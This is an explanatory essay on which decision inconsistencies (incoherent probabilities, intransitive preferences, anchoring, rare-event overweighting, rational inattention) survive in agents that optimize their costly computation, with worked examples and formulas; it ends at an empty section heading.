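# Which decision inconsistencies survive in agents that optimize their own computation

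## What is an inconsistent decision, and what does it mean to optimize one's own computation?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure how things will turn out. Under the standard theory, the agent may want anything, provided that its choices and beliefs fit together. An inconsistency is a set of choices or judgements that breaks one of the standard rules for fitting together. It nearly always involves more than one choice. For example, an agent can consistently take tea over coffee, but if it also takes coffee over water and water over tea, its choices form a cycle, which the rules forbid.

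Making decisions consistent takes thought, which uses time and energy that the agent could spend on something else. Past some point, the agent does better by leaving an inconsistency in place. Which inconsistencies, then, would survive in an agent that used its computation as well as possible? Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have each worked on parts of the answer, mostly with people in mind. The same question now applies to language models, which use computation for every word of reasoning they generate.

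### The rules, and two ways to lose money by breaking them

Most of the rules belong to expected utility theory. The expected utility of an option is the average of how much the agent values each possible outcome, weighted by probability. The theory says that the agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a philosophical defence of the theory, derives it from four axioms about preferences. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Independence means that if it prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Oslo, it also prefers a ticket with a 10% chance of Rome to an otherwise identical ticket with a 10% chance of Oslo. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome counts as infinitely better than another.

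An agent's beliefs are incoherent if the probabilities it states break the rules of probability. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, a logical truth must have probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible events happens must be the sum of their separate probabilities. Two further requirements are stability over time and indifference to wording. Stability means that the agent still wants to follow its plans when the time comes, unless it has learned something new. If it is indifferent to wording, an operation with a 90% survival rate looks no better to it than one with a 10% death rate. The four axioms do not cover wording, because they apply to outcomes, not to descriptions of them.

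The traditional argument for obeying these rules is that a clever opponent can take money from anyone who doesn't. For beliefs, the opponent uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a minimal example. An agent assigns probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial, so it will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and the same for a bet that returns a dollar if it is false. If a bookmaker sells it both bets, the agent pays $1.02 and is certain to get back only one dollar. The bookmaker's guaranteed profit of two cents on a one-dollar stake measures the agent's exploitability. An agent can also be exploited through the way it changes its beliefs. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, builds a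 set of three bets, the last placed later than the other two, that again costs the agent two cents in every case.

For preferences, the device is a money pump. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because the $1,000 gap in pay outweighs the prestige. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The professor accepts each swap and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

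A professor who saw all three offers coming would refuse the second one, since accepting it leads back to A minus the fees. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. Now the dean first asks for a fee to let the professor keep A for good. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B for good, and after another refusal offers C in place of A. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a fee. If the fee is small, the professor pays it, even though refusing all three offers would have secured A for free. Foresight does not help here, because the professor's circular preferences make it impossible to stick to all three refusals.

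These arguments establish less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the sure loss in a Dutch book is only a possible loss, since the agent can decline to bet or may never meet a bookmaker. If the incoherence concerns a very complicated logical truth, the bookmaker may also not know enough to exploit it. An agent can be inconsistent even if nobody exploits it.

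### From good enough to the best program

In expected utility theory, the ideal agent's thinking takes no time or effort. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), a draft for the RAND Corporation, instead proposed a model for organisms "of limited computational ability". The phrase "bounded rationality" came later, in a 1957 book, according to Competition Policy International. Simon's agent satisfices, which means it sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone booking a conference hotel who wants a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast. They book the first room that meets these criteria and would reject an excellent $100 room six miles away, which they would probably regret on reflection.

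Satisficing describes a lot of real behaviour, but it leaves open where to set the standard and whether some other procedure would do better. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), wanted an answer that an engineer could use. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. An obvious repair is to pick, for each move, the best sequence of computations that fits in the time available. But picking that sequence is itself a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move. Their solution was to optimize over programs. A given machine *M* can run only a certain set of programs, $\mathcal{L}_M$, and each program *l* earns some average score *V* across the environments **E** that it will face. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the best score:

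$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Such a program exists by definition, even if nobody knows what it is. It is easy to find in a toy case. Suppose a machine has three procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is six seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs the five-second procedure, even though the seven-second one would give a better answer.

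Nothing in this definition mentions transitivity or coherence. The program gets its score from results, and if an inconsistent program scores best on that machine then it is the bounded-optimal one. Nor is the fully consistent ideal just slightly too expensive. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proved that unless one action is best whatever the truth turns out to be, no tractable procedure can always pick the best action in the light of the evidence. (Tractable means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and the proof assumes a standard conjecture of complexity theory.)

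Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, carried bounded optimality over to human psychology. A mind has a limited stock of heuristics *h* that it can run, and the resource-rational one is the best after subtracting the cost of thinking:

$$h^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h]$$

The cost is an opportunity cost, because time and attention spent on one decision are unavailable for the next. A researcher who can choose both the available heuristics and their costs after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths tell researchers to revise these assumptions when predictions fail, but to base the revisions on the available evidence about the mind's limits. They offer the approach as a way to build models, not as a finished standard for judging people.

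### What one more thought is worth

The same subtraction gives the value of a single computation, which is the improvement the agent can expect in its decision minus a penalty for the resources the computation uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the rule that the agent keeps computing while some computation has positive value and acts when none does. Deciding what to think about, and for how long, is called metareasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models.

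*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which an agent must pick one of two options, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The agent knows that one option pays off half the time. The other has an unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so both have an expected payoff of 1/2. Suppose the agent can simulate the uncertain option once before choosing. The simulation has a 1/2 chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the estimate for that option rises to 2/3 and the agent picks it. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent picks the other option, which is still worth 1/2. The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, so the simulation raises the expected payoff by 1/12, or about 0.083. It is worth running if the payoff lost by running it is less than that.

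An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop simulating too early. Suppose each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the agent's utility and the first one succeeded. Another success would confirm the agent's choice, and a failure would only bring its estimate back to 1/2, equal to the known option, so a second simulation alone cannot improve the decision. But two failures in a row would change the agent's choice. A plan that allows for this gains 1/60 (about 0.017) on average from better decisions and loses 0.013 on average to simulation, so continuing is slightly better than stopping. Hay and colleagues prove that an agent looking one step ahead never makes the opposite mistake of simulating when it should stop. They also show that the best policy in this problem runs at most 22 simulations when each subtracts 0.01, and at most 247 when each subtracts 0.001.

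An agent that thinks in this way can look erratic from the outside. With a computation penalty of 0.08, it simulates once and then acts, so if it considers the same two options afresh on Monday and Tuesday, it may well make different choices.

Another of their cases breaks the rule economists call regularity, that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Option X is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and option Y either 0.25 or 1.75, all with even chances. Looking up the true value of either reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. Suppose X is actually worth 1.5 and Y 1.75. With only these two on the menu, looking up Y first would not change the agent's choice, because even at 0.25 Y would beat X's average of 0. The agent therefore looks up X and finds 1.5. Looking up Y as well would gain 0.125 on average, less than the 0.2 it would lose, so it takes X. Now add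 an option Z that is worth exactly 1. If Y turned out to be worth 0.25, the agent would now take Z instead, which makes Y the better option to look up. The agent finds 1.75 and takes Y. Adding Z has moved the agent from X to Y, even though it never chooses Z and makes no mistake at any step.

### Who pays for the optimizing?

These calculations leave out the effort of doing them. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, begins from the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey expected utility theory, even when the computation takes more effort than the prize is worth. An agent could try to weigh that effort against the prize, but if computing digits takes effort, optimizing its own thinking presumably does too. It then has to decide how to decide, how to decide that, and so on.

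Lipman's example is a choice between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can guess, try to find out, look for a better method of finding out, or buy a book of methods, and each possibility enlarges the problem. Lipman proved that if the modeller keeps enlarging it past every finite stage, the process eventually settles on a set of options that already includes every way the agent could refine its view of them. The agent then takes whichever option looks best, so assuming an optimal procedure involves no contradiction. This result is about models, and Thorstad objects that the higher levels of the enlarged problem look less and less like any problem a limited agent faces. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects more bluntly that metareasoning replaces one perfectly rational calculation with another.

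Most researchers avoid the regress by assuming that the agent doesn't have to solve the optimization problem itself. For Lieder and Griffiths, evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it in advance and left the agent with simple rules. For Russell and Subramanian, a designer solves it. Either way, the optimization is done once and used for many decisions. This answer seems right as far as it goes, but whether the agent's rules are optimal then needs to be checked. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, compared people's risky choices with the best heuristics available to them and estimated that the choices were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be.

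The other usual answer is that agents only act "as if" they used the formula, just as mechanics can predict an expert billiards player's shots even if the player never studied it. This answer is reasonable when agents have had enough practice and feedback, but much weaker for a once-in-a-lifetime decision. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) takes a middle position, that a little metareasoning can work better than either none or perfect metareasoning.

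If a policy for thinking is good, are the choices it produces rational? The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that where deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, the rational thing is to be irrational. Simon's followers mostly avoid this paradox by calling a choice rational whenever sensible deliberation produced it. Thorstad thinks this is too permissive. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many clever people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Accepting quick answers without checking them may be an excellent policy overall, but this answer is still wrong, as the people who gave it usually admit when someone shows them. Thorstad would judge the policy and the answer separately. That seems better, and it means that "optimal inconsistency" can describe the inconsistent output of an optimal policy without contradiction.

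### Three fates of an inconsistency

An inconsistency in an agent of this sort can disappear once outcomes include the time and effort spent thinking. This happens in the case of X, Y and Z, where "X after one look" and "Y after two looks" are different outcomes from plain X and plain Y. When plans are described this way, the agent always chooses the one with the highest expected payoff. Redescription needs a limit, because enough of it can make any behaviour consistent. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. This clearly allows differences in time and effort, but rules out a gloomier description of the same operation.

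An inconsistency can also remain after the outcomes are described in full, but shrink as the penalty for computation falls. For example, an agent might estimate the chance of rain from one batch of simulations and the chance of no rain from another, and report 0.51 for each. The penalty for simulating explains the error but doesn't remove it, so the bookmaker can still take the two cents. Running four times as many simulations will roughly halve the typical gap. Many inconsistencies would pass both tests, so the outcomes should be described in full first, and the penalty varied only for the inconsistencies that remain. The switch from X to Y, for instance, disappears under a full description, but it also disappears when the penalty for a look is less than 0.125.

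An inconsistency may instead remain no matter how much computation the agent can do. The agent may have conflicting goals or a habit, learned in training, of responding to wording. It may also be that no amount of computation would settle the question. The difference between inconsistencies that shrink with more computation and those that remain can be slight. A fast enough computer can calculate any particular digit of π, but for every computer there is a digit further out that it can only guess.

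## Which biases of human judgement are optimal when thinking is costly?

Psychologists call a systematic departure from logic, probability or expected utility theory a cognitive bias, and they have reported dozens since the 1970s. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who discovered many of them, attributed them to heuristics, quick rules of thought that usually work but sometimes fail. Researchers have built three models to show that particular biases are nevertheless resource-rational. These biases are staying too close to the first number one hears, giving rare disasters too much weight, and deciding after very little thought. Lieder and Griffiths confirm that all three models fit their general formula, although the model of rare disasters uses a fixed limit on thinking instead of a penalty for it.

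### Why an estimate stops near its starting point

In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates than people who had seen a low one. This effect is called anchoring, and the number is the anchor. Anchoring can make a person's probability estimates incoherent. Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain tomorrow after being asked whether it is above or below 80%, and later estimates the chance of a dry day after being asked the same question about that. The anchor may raise both estimates, so that they add up to more than 100%.

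Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, adjust it, and stop too soon. The resource-rational model keeps this account and adds a reason for stopping. In the model, a person finds some values of the quantity more plausible than others but can't directly find the middle of this belief. They can only compare two values at a time. They start at the anchor and consider a small random change, up or down. If the new value is more plausible, they move to it. If it is less plausible, they sometimes move anyway, accepting a value half as plausible as the current one half the time. They then repeat the process from wherever they are. This procedure is called the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. After enough steps, it visits each value in proportion to its plausibility, wherever it started.

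On average, each step removes roughly the same fraction of the distance that still separates the estimate from the middle of the belief. Say that the anchor starts a distance *d* away, that a fraction *r* of the distance survives each step, and that the time for one step is worth *c*. The total loss after *t* steps is then

$$L(t) = d\,r^{t} + c\,t$$

Each step of adjustment reduces the error by less than the step before, but takes the same amount of time. Suppose the anchor is 80%, the person's belief centres on 30%, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and the time for a step is worth two percentage points of error.

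| Steps | Distance left | Time penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 8 | 28.5 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 16 | 24.4 |
| 12 | 3.4 | 24 | 27.4 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 |

The best plan is to stop after eight steps, at about 38%, because a ninth step would remove only 1.7 points of bias and its time is worth two. (The example ignores random scatter in the estimate, which more steps would not remove.) If the time for each step were worth a tenth as much, the person should take 18 steps, leaving a bias of 0.9 points. If it were worth a hundredth as much, they should take 28 steps, leaving 0.1 points. The bias therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the value of a step's time, and some bias remains as long as that time has any value.

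The model's designers compared it with published experiments. They used an online survey to measure what people believed about each quantity and how unsure they were. For each experiment they then fitted the size of a typical step and the penalty for each step, with a separate penalty wherever the experimenters had varied people's motivation or mental load. In one experiment, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people to estimate 15 quantities, giving half of them a low anchor and half a high one. The gap between the two groups' estimates was on average 48% of the gap between the anchors. The model gives 53%. In other experiments, by Epley and Gilovich, people supplied their own anchors. For example, many people who have to guess the boiling point of water on Mount Everest think of 100 °C and adjust downwards. On average, people covered 81% of the distance from their anchor to the right answer, and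 the model also gives 81%. When people also had to keep eight letters in mind, they covered 72% of the distance, compared with 101% when they did not. The model gives 83% and 102%.

Russo and Schoemaker gave each student an anchor by adding 400 to the last three digits of their telephone number, then asked what year Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The students' answers rose roughly linearly with the anchor. This follows from the model, in which people don't know how far off a given anchor is, so the number of steps is fixed in advance for a whole class of questions. In the example above, eight steps leave 17% of the starting distance, whether that distance was 50 or 500.

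Rewards for accuracy reduce anchoring when people supply their own anchor, but usually not when the experimenter supplies it. The model explains both results with one mechanism, although some psychologists had concluded that there must be two. People know much less about the quantities that experimenters supply anchors for. They consider the values around such an anchor almost equally likely, so a step in the wrong direction looks almost as good as a step in the right one, and extra steps don't take them further from the anchor. The model's designers took the numbers of steps they had fitted to people's own anchors, five without a reward and nine with one, and applied them to supplied anchors. The simulated people adjusted by 44% with or without a reward. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson had found that rewards help more with supplied anchors if people know which way to adjust. The model reproduces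 this too, but greatly overestimates the effect. Rewards cut anchoring by 42% in the simulation and by 8% in the experiment. In a companion study, the designers confirmed the model's most basic prediction, that people adjust further when errors are more expensive and less far when time is more expensive.

The explanation so far covers how people adjust from an anchor. The designers suggest that a sensible person might start from even a telephone number because, in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 500 probably has a reason to mention 500, and a person who knows little about the matter can't easily find a better starting point. (In the Attila study, people's unaided guesses averaged about AD 950 and the right answer is 451, so most of the anchors were closer to the truth than the guesses were.) This is plausible for many questions, but in other experiments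 people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for ordinary goods, and the designers leave open whether people choose their anchors rationally. Faster thinking would allow more steps of adjustment, and enough steps would erase the anchor's effect if it were only a starting point. But if the person treats the anchor as evidence, it changes the belief itself, and more steps only bring the estimate closer to that changed belief, even when the anchor came from a wheel of fortune.

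### Why rare disasters come to mind

Many decisions depend on more possible outcomes than anyone has time to imagine. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu asked which outcomes an agent should imagine if it has time for only a few. Each imagined outcome is a sample. Sampling outcomes as often as they would really happen fails badly when one of them is a rare disaster. Suppose a Russian roulette player has a five in six chance of surviving, the thrill of survival is worth 1, and death is worth minus a billion. An agent that samples outcomes at their true probabilities needs 51 samples to be 99.99% sure of declining to play. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, it needs almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of imagining the disaster at all.

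A better policy is to imagine an outcome *o* with a frequency proportional to its probability times its stakes:

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\lvert u(o) - \bar{u}\rvert$$

Here *p* is the outcome's probability, *u* is how much the agent would gain or lose from it, and $\bar{u}$ is what the agent gains on average from decisions of this kind. Lieder and colleagues call this method utility-weighted sampling. An agent using it to consider Russian roulette would almost certainly sample death first.

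The formula comes from the fact that an estimate's expected squared error is the square of its bias (how far off it is on average) plus its variance (how much it varies from one attempt to the next). Obvious sampling has no bias, but with few samples its variance is very large when the stakes are uneven. Utility-weighted sampling accepts some bias in return for the lowest possible variance. This trade is close to optimal only when the number of samples is large, because bias then matters much less than variance. That is a weakness in a theory about small samples, but the policy also does well in the examples with few samples.

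For instance, suppose an agent must choose between a sure $1 and a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The ticket is worth $9 on average, so an agent that cares only about average winnings should take it. The ticket beats the sure dollar by $98 if it wins and falls short by $2 if it loses. The agent imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability times these stakes, which is 9.8 for winning and 1.8 for losing, so 84% of the outcomes it imagines are wins. If it imagines two outcomes, picks the option that did better more often and tosses a coin when they tie, it takes the ticket 84% of the time. If only 10% of the outcomes it imagined were wins, it would see no win in 81% of its pairs, and in those cases it would take the dollar.

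But if someone asks how often such tickets win, an agent that counts what came to mind will answer 84% instead of 10%. People err in the same direction. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they overestimated its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They were about right on headaches and overestimated murder about 160-fold. However, the extreme events were also rarer, and people tend to overestimate anything rare. An earlier experiment by Madan and colleagues avoids this problem by making the extreme outcome as common as the alternative. Players repeatedly chose between doors, and a risky door gave either 40 points or none (or took away 40 or none). Afterwards, players tended to recall the 40 first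 and to overestimate how often it had come up. The model correctly predicts the direction of this error but often exaggerates its size.

Utility-weighted sampling can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose one option is $2,400 for sure, and the other gives a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the sure $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500, and most people then choose the $2,500 option. This switch, called the Allais paradox, violates independence because the same chance was removed from both options. In the model, the 1% chance of missing out on $2,400 makes up 42% of the imagined outcomes in the first choice. In the second choice, the largest possible difference is winning $2,500 when the other option pays nothing, which favours the $2,500 option.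 With ten samples per choice, a number fitted to different data, the model picks the sure $2,400 56% of the time in the first choice and the $2,500 option 50.4% of the time in the second. This is barely a reversal, and fewer samples would give a larger one. With very many samples the reversal disappears, and the agent chooses the $2,500 option both times because it is worth $9 more on average in either choice.

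Whether the frequency errors also disappear depends on how the agent uses its samples. In the model, the agent corrects for oversampling extreme outcomes by giving each outcome less weight the more extreme it is. Its remaining overestimates then halve each time it doubles the number of samples. If an agent only counts its samples, then the longer it imagines lottery tickets, the more firmly it settles on 84%. Its choices will still be right in the long run, because the option that wins more of the imagined comparisons also has the higher expected utility. An agent that nobody asks about frequencies therefore has little reason to correct its beliefs about them. A later model, in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, makes the degree of over-representation depend on how much time the agent has.

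### How little thought is enough

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask how many samples an agent should take before it acts. They started from a puzzle about people's predictions. When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to guess its total baking time, the median guess is close to the best possible prediction, but individual guesses vary about as widely as the plausible baking times themselves. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out that the accuracy comes from averaging over many people, each of whom might know of only a few cases. Vul and colleagues think instead that each person has a detailed belief about the distribution of baking times but draws only one or a few samples from it before answering.

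The two explanations fit much of the same data, but they predict different effects from more thinking. Someone who knows only three cakes will not learn about a fourth by thinking longer. Vul and colleagues cite some evidence for their explanation. When people guess the same quantity twice, the errors in their two guesses are less alike if more time passes between them, as they would be if people forgot their first sample and drew a new one.

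A choice between two actions shows why one sample might be enough. If one action is right with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, an ideal agent always takes the first and is right 70% of the time. An agent that draws one sample takes the first action 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, so it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the higher probability instead varies between decisions, with every value from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, the ideal agent is right 75% of the time and an agent that guesses blindly is right 50% of the time. One sample gives 66.7%, which is two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Going with the majority of three samples gives 70%, and the majority of five gives 71.4%.

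Samples take time that the agent could spend on the next decision. Suppose that carrying out an action takes as long as drawing ten samples, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one nothing. In the time it takes to carry out one action, an agent that draws one sample per decision earns 0.61 on average, compared with 0.54 for three samples and 0.50 for none. If sampling becomes ten times faster, the best number of samples rises to five, and if a hundred times faster, to 17. Vul and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that an action takes about as long as ten samples in most laboratory tasks, but they call this speculation.

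They also checked whether people take more samples when more is at stake. In experiments where one lever pays off 70% of the time and another 30%, people often pull the first lever about 70% of the time, as an agent that took one sample per decision would, instead of always pulling it. Across 25 such experiments, people came closer to always choosing the better option when the reward for doing so was larger. The correlation between the stakes and the number of samples that people seemed to take was 0.61 (both on logarithmic scales). But the case for taking few samples assumes that all errors are about equally bad. Vul and colleagues use Russian roulette as an example where this assumption fails. They suggest that people might sample high-stakes outcomes more often, and Lieder and colleagues worked out that policy.

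A few samples are enough for choosing, but they give poor probability estimates. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 50% and the chance of rain with wind is 40%. An agent imagines three days to estimate the first and three new days to estimate the second. About a quarter of the time, it will judge rain with wind more likely than rain, which is incoherent. With 100 samples per estimate, this happens about 7% of the time, and with 1,000 practically never.

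Using the same three imagined days for both questions takes less computation than drawing 1,000 samples, and it prevents this mistake, because every day with rain and wind is also a day with rain. The agent's estimates may still be far from the truth, but they will be consistent with each other. The agent needs memory more than speed to do this. People seem to reuse samples when they can, and Vul and colleagues report that two guesses by the same person are less similar if that person has poorer working memory. So this kind of agent can be incoherent because it forgets its samples, as well as because it draws too few.

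It is less clear how much of people's actual incoherence comes from small samples. Vul and colleagues exclude judgements such as how likely one thing is to cause another, for which people seem to draw on many samples or on their whole belief. Random noise on its own also can't explain why most people in the best-known experiments commit the conjunction fallacy, which is the error of ranking a combination as more likely than one of its parts. An agent that draws separate samples of the same size for the combination and the part will make this error less than half the time, however few samples it takes.

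### Can a resource limit excuse any error?

Nobody has measured how much time or effort a mental step takes, which weakens all three models. The anchoring model's designers inferred it from the same estimates they wanted to explain. Depending on the experiment, they arrived at anything from 5 to 1,000 steps, with a typical step size of 0.01 to 488 units. They point out, fairly, that the units differ between questions and that many small steps have much the same effect as a few large ones. Lieder and colleagues needed four samples per choice to fit one set of experiments and ten to fit another. This freedom to adjust a model can make almost any behaviour look optimal. If people pay too little attention to the probabilities an experimenter gives them, for example, their choices alone may not show whether they decide optimally with a distorted sense of probability or understand the probabilities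 and decide badly.

Other researchers raised this point when Lieder and Griffiths published their general proposal. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus accused them of explaining irrationality away. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford objected that modellers have no principled way to decide which limits to assume. Bates, Sims and Jacobs suggested that modellers should assume only limits on how much information a channel can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reject this rule because a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory. They think their own requirement for evidence is enough, and that a modeller can meet it by testing the assumed limit.

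Their main reply is that the approach is meant for building models, not for proving people rational. They agree with the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev that the method could not prove people resource-rational even if they were, and that its successes show only that the assumption is useful. They also argue that isolated errors can't refute the assumption, since a good mechanism only has to do well on average over the situations it is adapted to.

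This defence of the method works, but it gives up the claim that most readers take away from this research, that particular biases are optimal. Appealing to averages also adds another free choice, because researchers must decide which situations to average over. When Davis and Marcus listed everyday failures of memory, Lieder and Griffiths granted that the brain's limited capacity doesn't make them inevitable. They suggested that human memory may suit our ancestors' problems, such as finding the way and dealing with other people, better than it suits ten-digit numbers. That may be true, but without independent evidence about those problems, the same explanation could be used to excuse almost any lapse. The approach as a whole therefore can't be refuted, as critics charge, though individual models do make predictions that can fail. The anchoring model, for example, overstated the effect of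 rewards fivefold.

A fair test would measure each person's beliefs, how fast they can take a mental step and what their time is worth, all in separate tasks. From these measurements alone, the model would have to predict how the same person behaves in a new situation, and do so better than a rival model that assumes no optimality. None of the three models has passed a test this strict, though some of the work comes close. The anchoring model's step counts were fitted to people's own anchors and then applied to supplied ones without refitting. Lieder and colleagues fitted their model of choice to one set of gambles and then predicted people's choices in 60 new ones. Its predictions were closer to the actual choice percentages than those of cumulative prospect theory, the standard descriptive theory, but it was less often right about which option people preferred (87% against 93%).

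Deriving the best heuristic from the task, instead of guessing it, also helps. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes an automated way to do this and applies it to a standard task in which people choose between several gambles using a table of payoffs. If the experimenter also hides the payoffs and charges a fee for each look, at least part of the cost of thinking is known in advance.

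Limited resources still don't explain some errors. These include the choice of anchors, lapses of memory, the conjunction fallacy, and an illusion that Mandelbaum and colleagues raised with Lieder and Griffiths, in which a heavy box can feel heavier on its own than together with two light boxes. Lieder and Griffiths reproduce the illusion with a model in which people estimate volume and density from noisy impressions, shift both estimates towards what is typical of objects, and multiply them. This may be the right explanation, but it doesn't involve the time or effort of thinking, and thinking for longer would not make the single box feel lighter.

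## How does costly attention make choices inconsistent?

The agents in the last section run short of time to think about what they already know. Economists have mostly studied a related problem, in which people have far more information available than they can take in. Christopher Sims proposed a theory of this problem, called rational inattention, in papers from 1998 and 2003. The agent chooses what to find out, gives up some of its payoff to learn it, and then takes the option that looks best. Its beliefs stay coherent because it updates them as probability theory requires, but its choices can still break several consistency rules. In laboratory experiments, people break at least one of these rules in the way the theory predicts.

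### Paying for information

The agent starts with a probability for each possible state of the world, such as a 50% chance that a job applicant is good. Before choosing, it picks a signal, which is anything that gives evidence about the state, such as an interview or a glance at a CV. It can design any signal, including one that is more precise about some states than others. The attention a signal requires depends only on how much uncertainty it removes on average.

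The theory usually measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy. If state *k* has probability $p_k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain, and highest when all states are equally likely. The mutual information between the signal and the state is the entropy before the signal minus the average entropy after it. The agent loses λ units of utility for each unit of mutual information.

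Measured with natural logarithms, the entropy of an even chance is 0.693. A signal that is right 75% of the time reduces it to 0.562, so the signal's cost is 0.131λ. The cost rises to 0.368λ for a signal that is right 90% of the time and to 0.693λ for one that is always right. Each additional point of accuracy therefore adds more to the cost than the one before.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), justify measuring the effort of attention by mutual information. They imagine an agent that learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which takes the same effort. Mutual information is proportional to the number of questions the agent needs on average. The measure therefore depends on how unsure the agent is of an answer, not on how hard the answer is to work out. If the agent thinks a 500-digit number is equally likely to be prime or not, the measure assigns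 the same effort to finding out as to learning how a fair coin landed.

### The choice rule

Matějka and McKay proved that an agent paying this price chooses option *i* in state *s* with probability

$$P(i \mid s) = \frac{p_i\, e^{v_i(s)/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{v_j(s)/\lambda}}$$

Here $v_i(s)$ is the payoff of option *i* in state *s*. The exponential makes better options more likely to be chosen, and a smaller λ makes this tendency stronger. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ, so an agent with more at stake behaves as if information were easier to get. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

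The prior weight $p_i$ is the probability that the agent will end up taking option *i*, as calculated before it learns anything. The weights are part of the agent's best strategy, and they have to pass a test. If *g*(*s*) is the starting probability of state *s*, then every option *i* must satisfy

$$\sum_s g(s)\,\frac{e^{v_i(s)/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{v_j(s)/\lambda}} \le 1$$

and the left-hand side, the option's score, must be exactly 1 for any option that the agent ever takes. The model doesn't charge the agent for finding these weights, so it does nothing about the regress of deciding how to decide.

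The rule makes choice random. Unless information is free, an agent that sometimes takes each of several options has some chance of taking any of them in every state, so it can choose differently in identical circumstances. If the options all look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the rule becomes the multinomial logit, which economists have long used to model consumers' choices among products.

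If some options look better than others beforehand, the weights bias the agent towards them. Suppose a safe option always pays 1/2, and a risky option pays nothing in state 1 and 1 in state 2. State 1 has probability 0.75, and λ is 0.25. The weights are then 0.83 for the safe option and 0.17 for the risky one. In state 2 the risky option pays twice as much as the safe one, but the agent takes it only 61% of the time, compared with 88% if the weights were equal. To an observer who knows the state, the agent looks biased towards the safe option. But state 2 is unlikely, so the expected gain from checking more carefully wouldn't justify the extra attention.

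### Options the agent never considers

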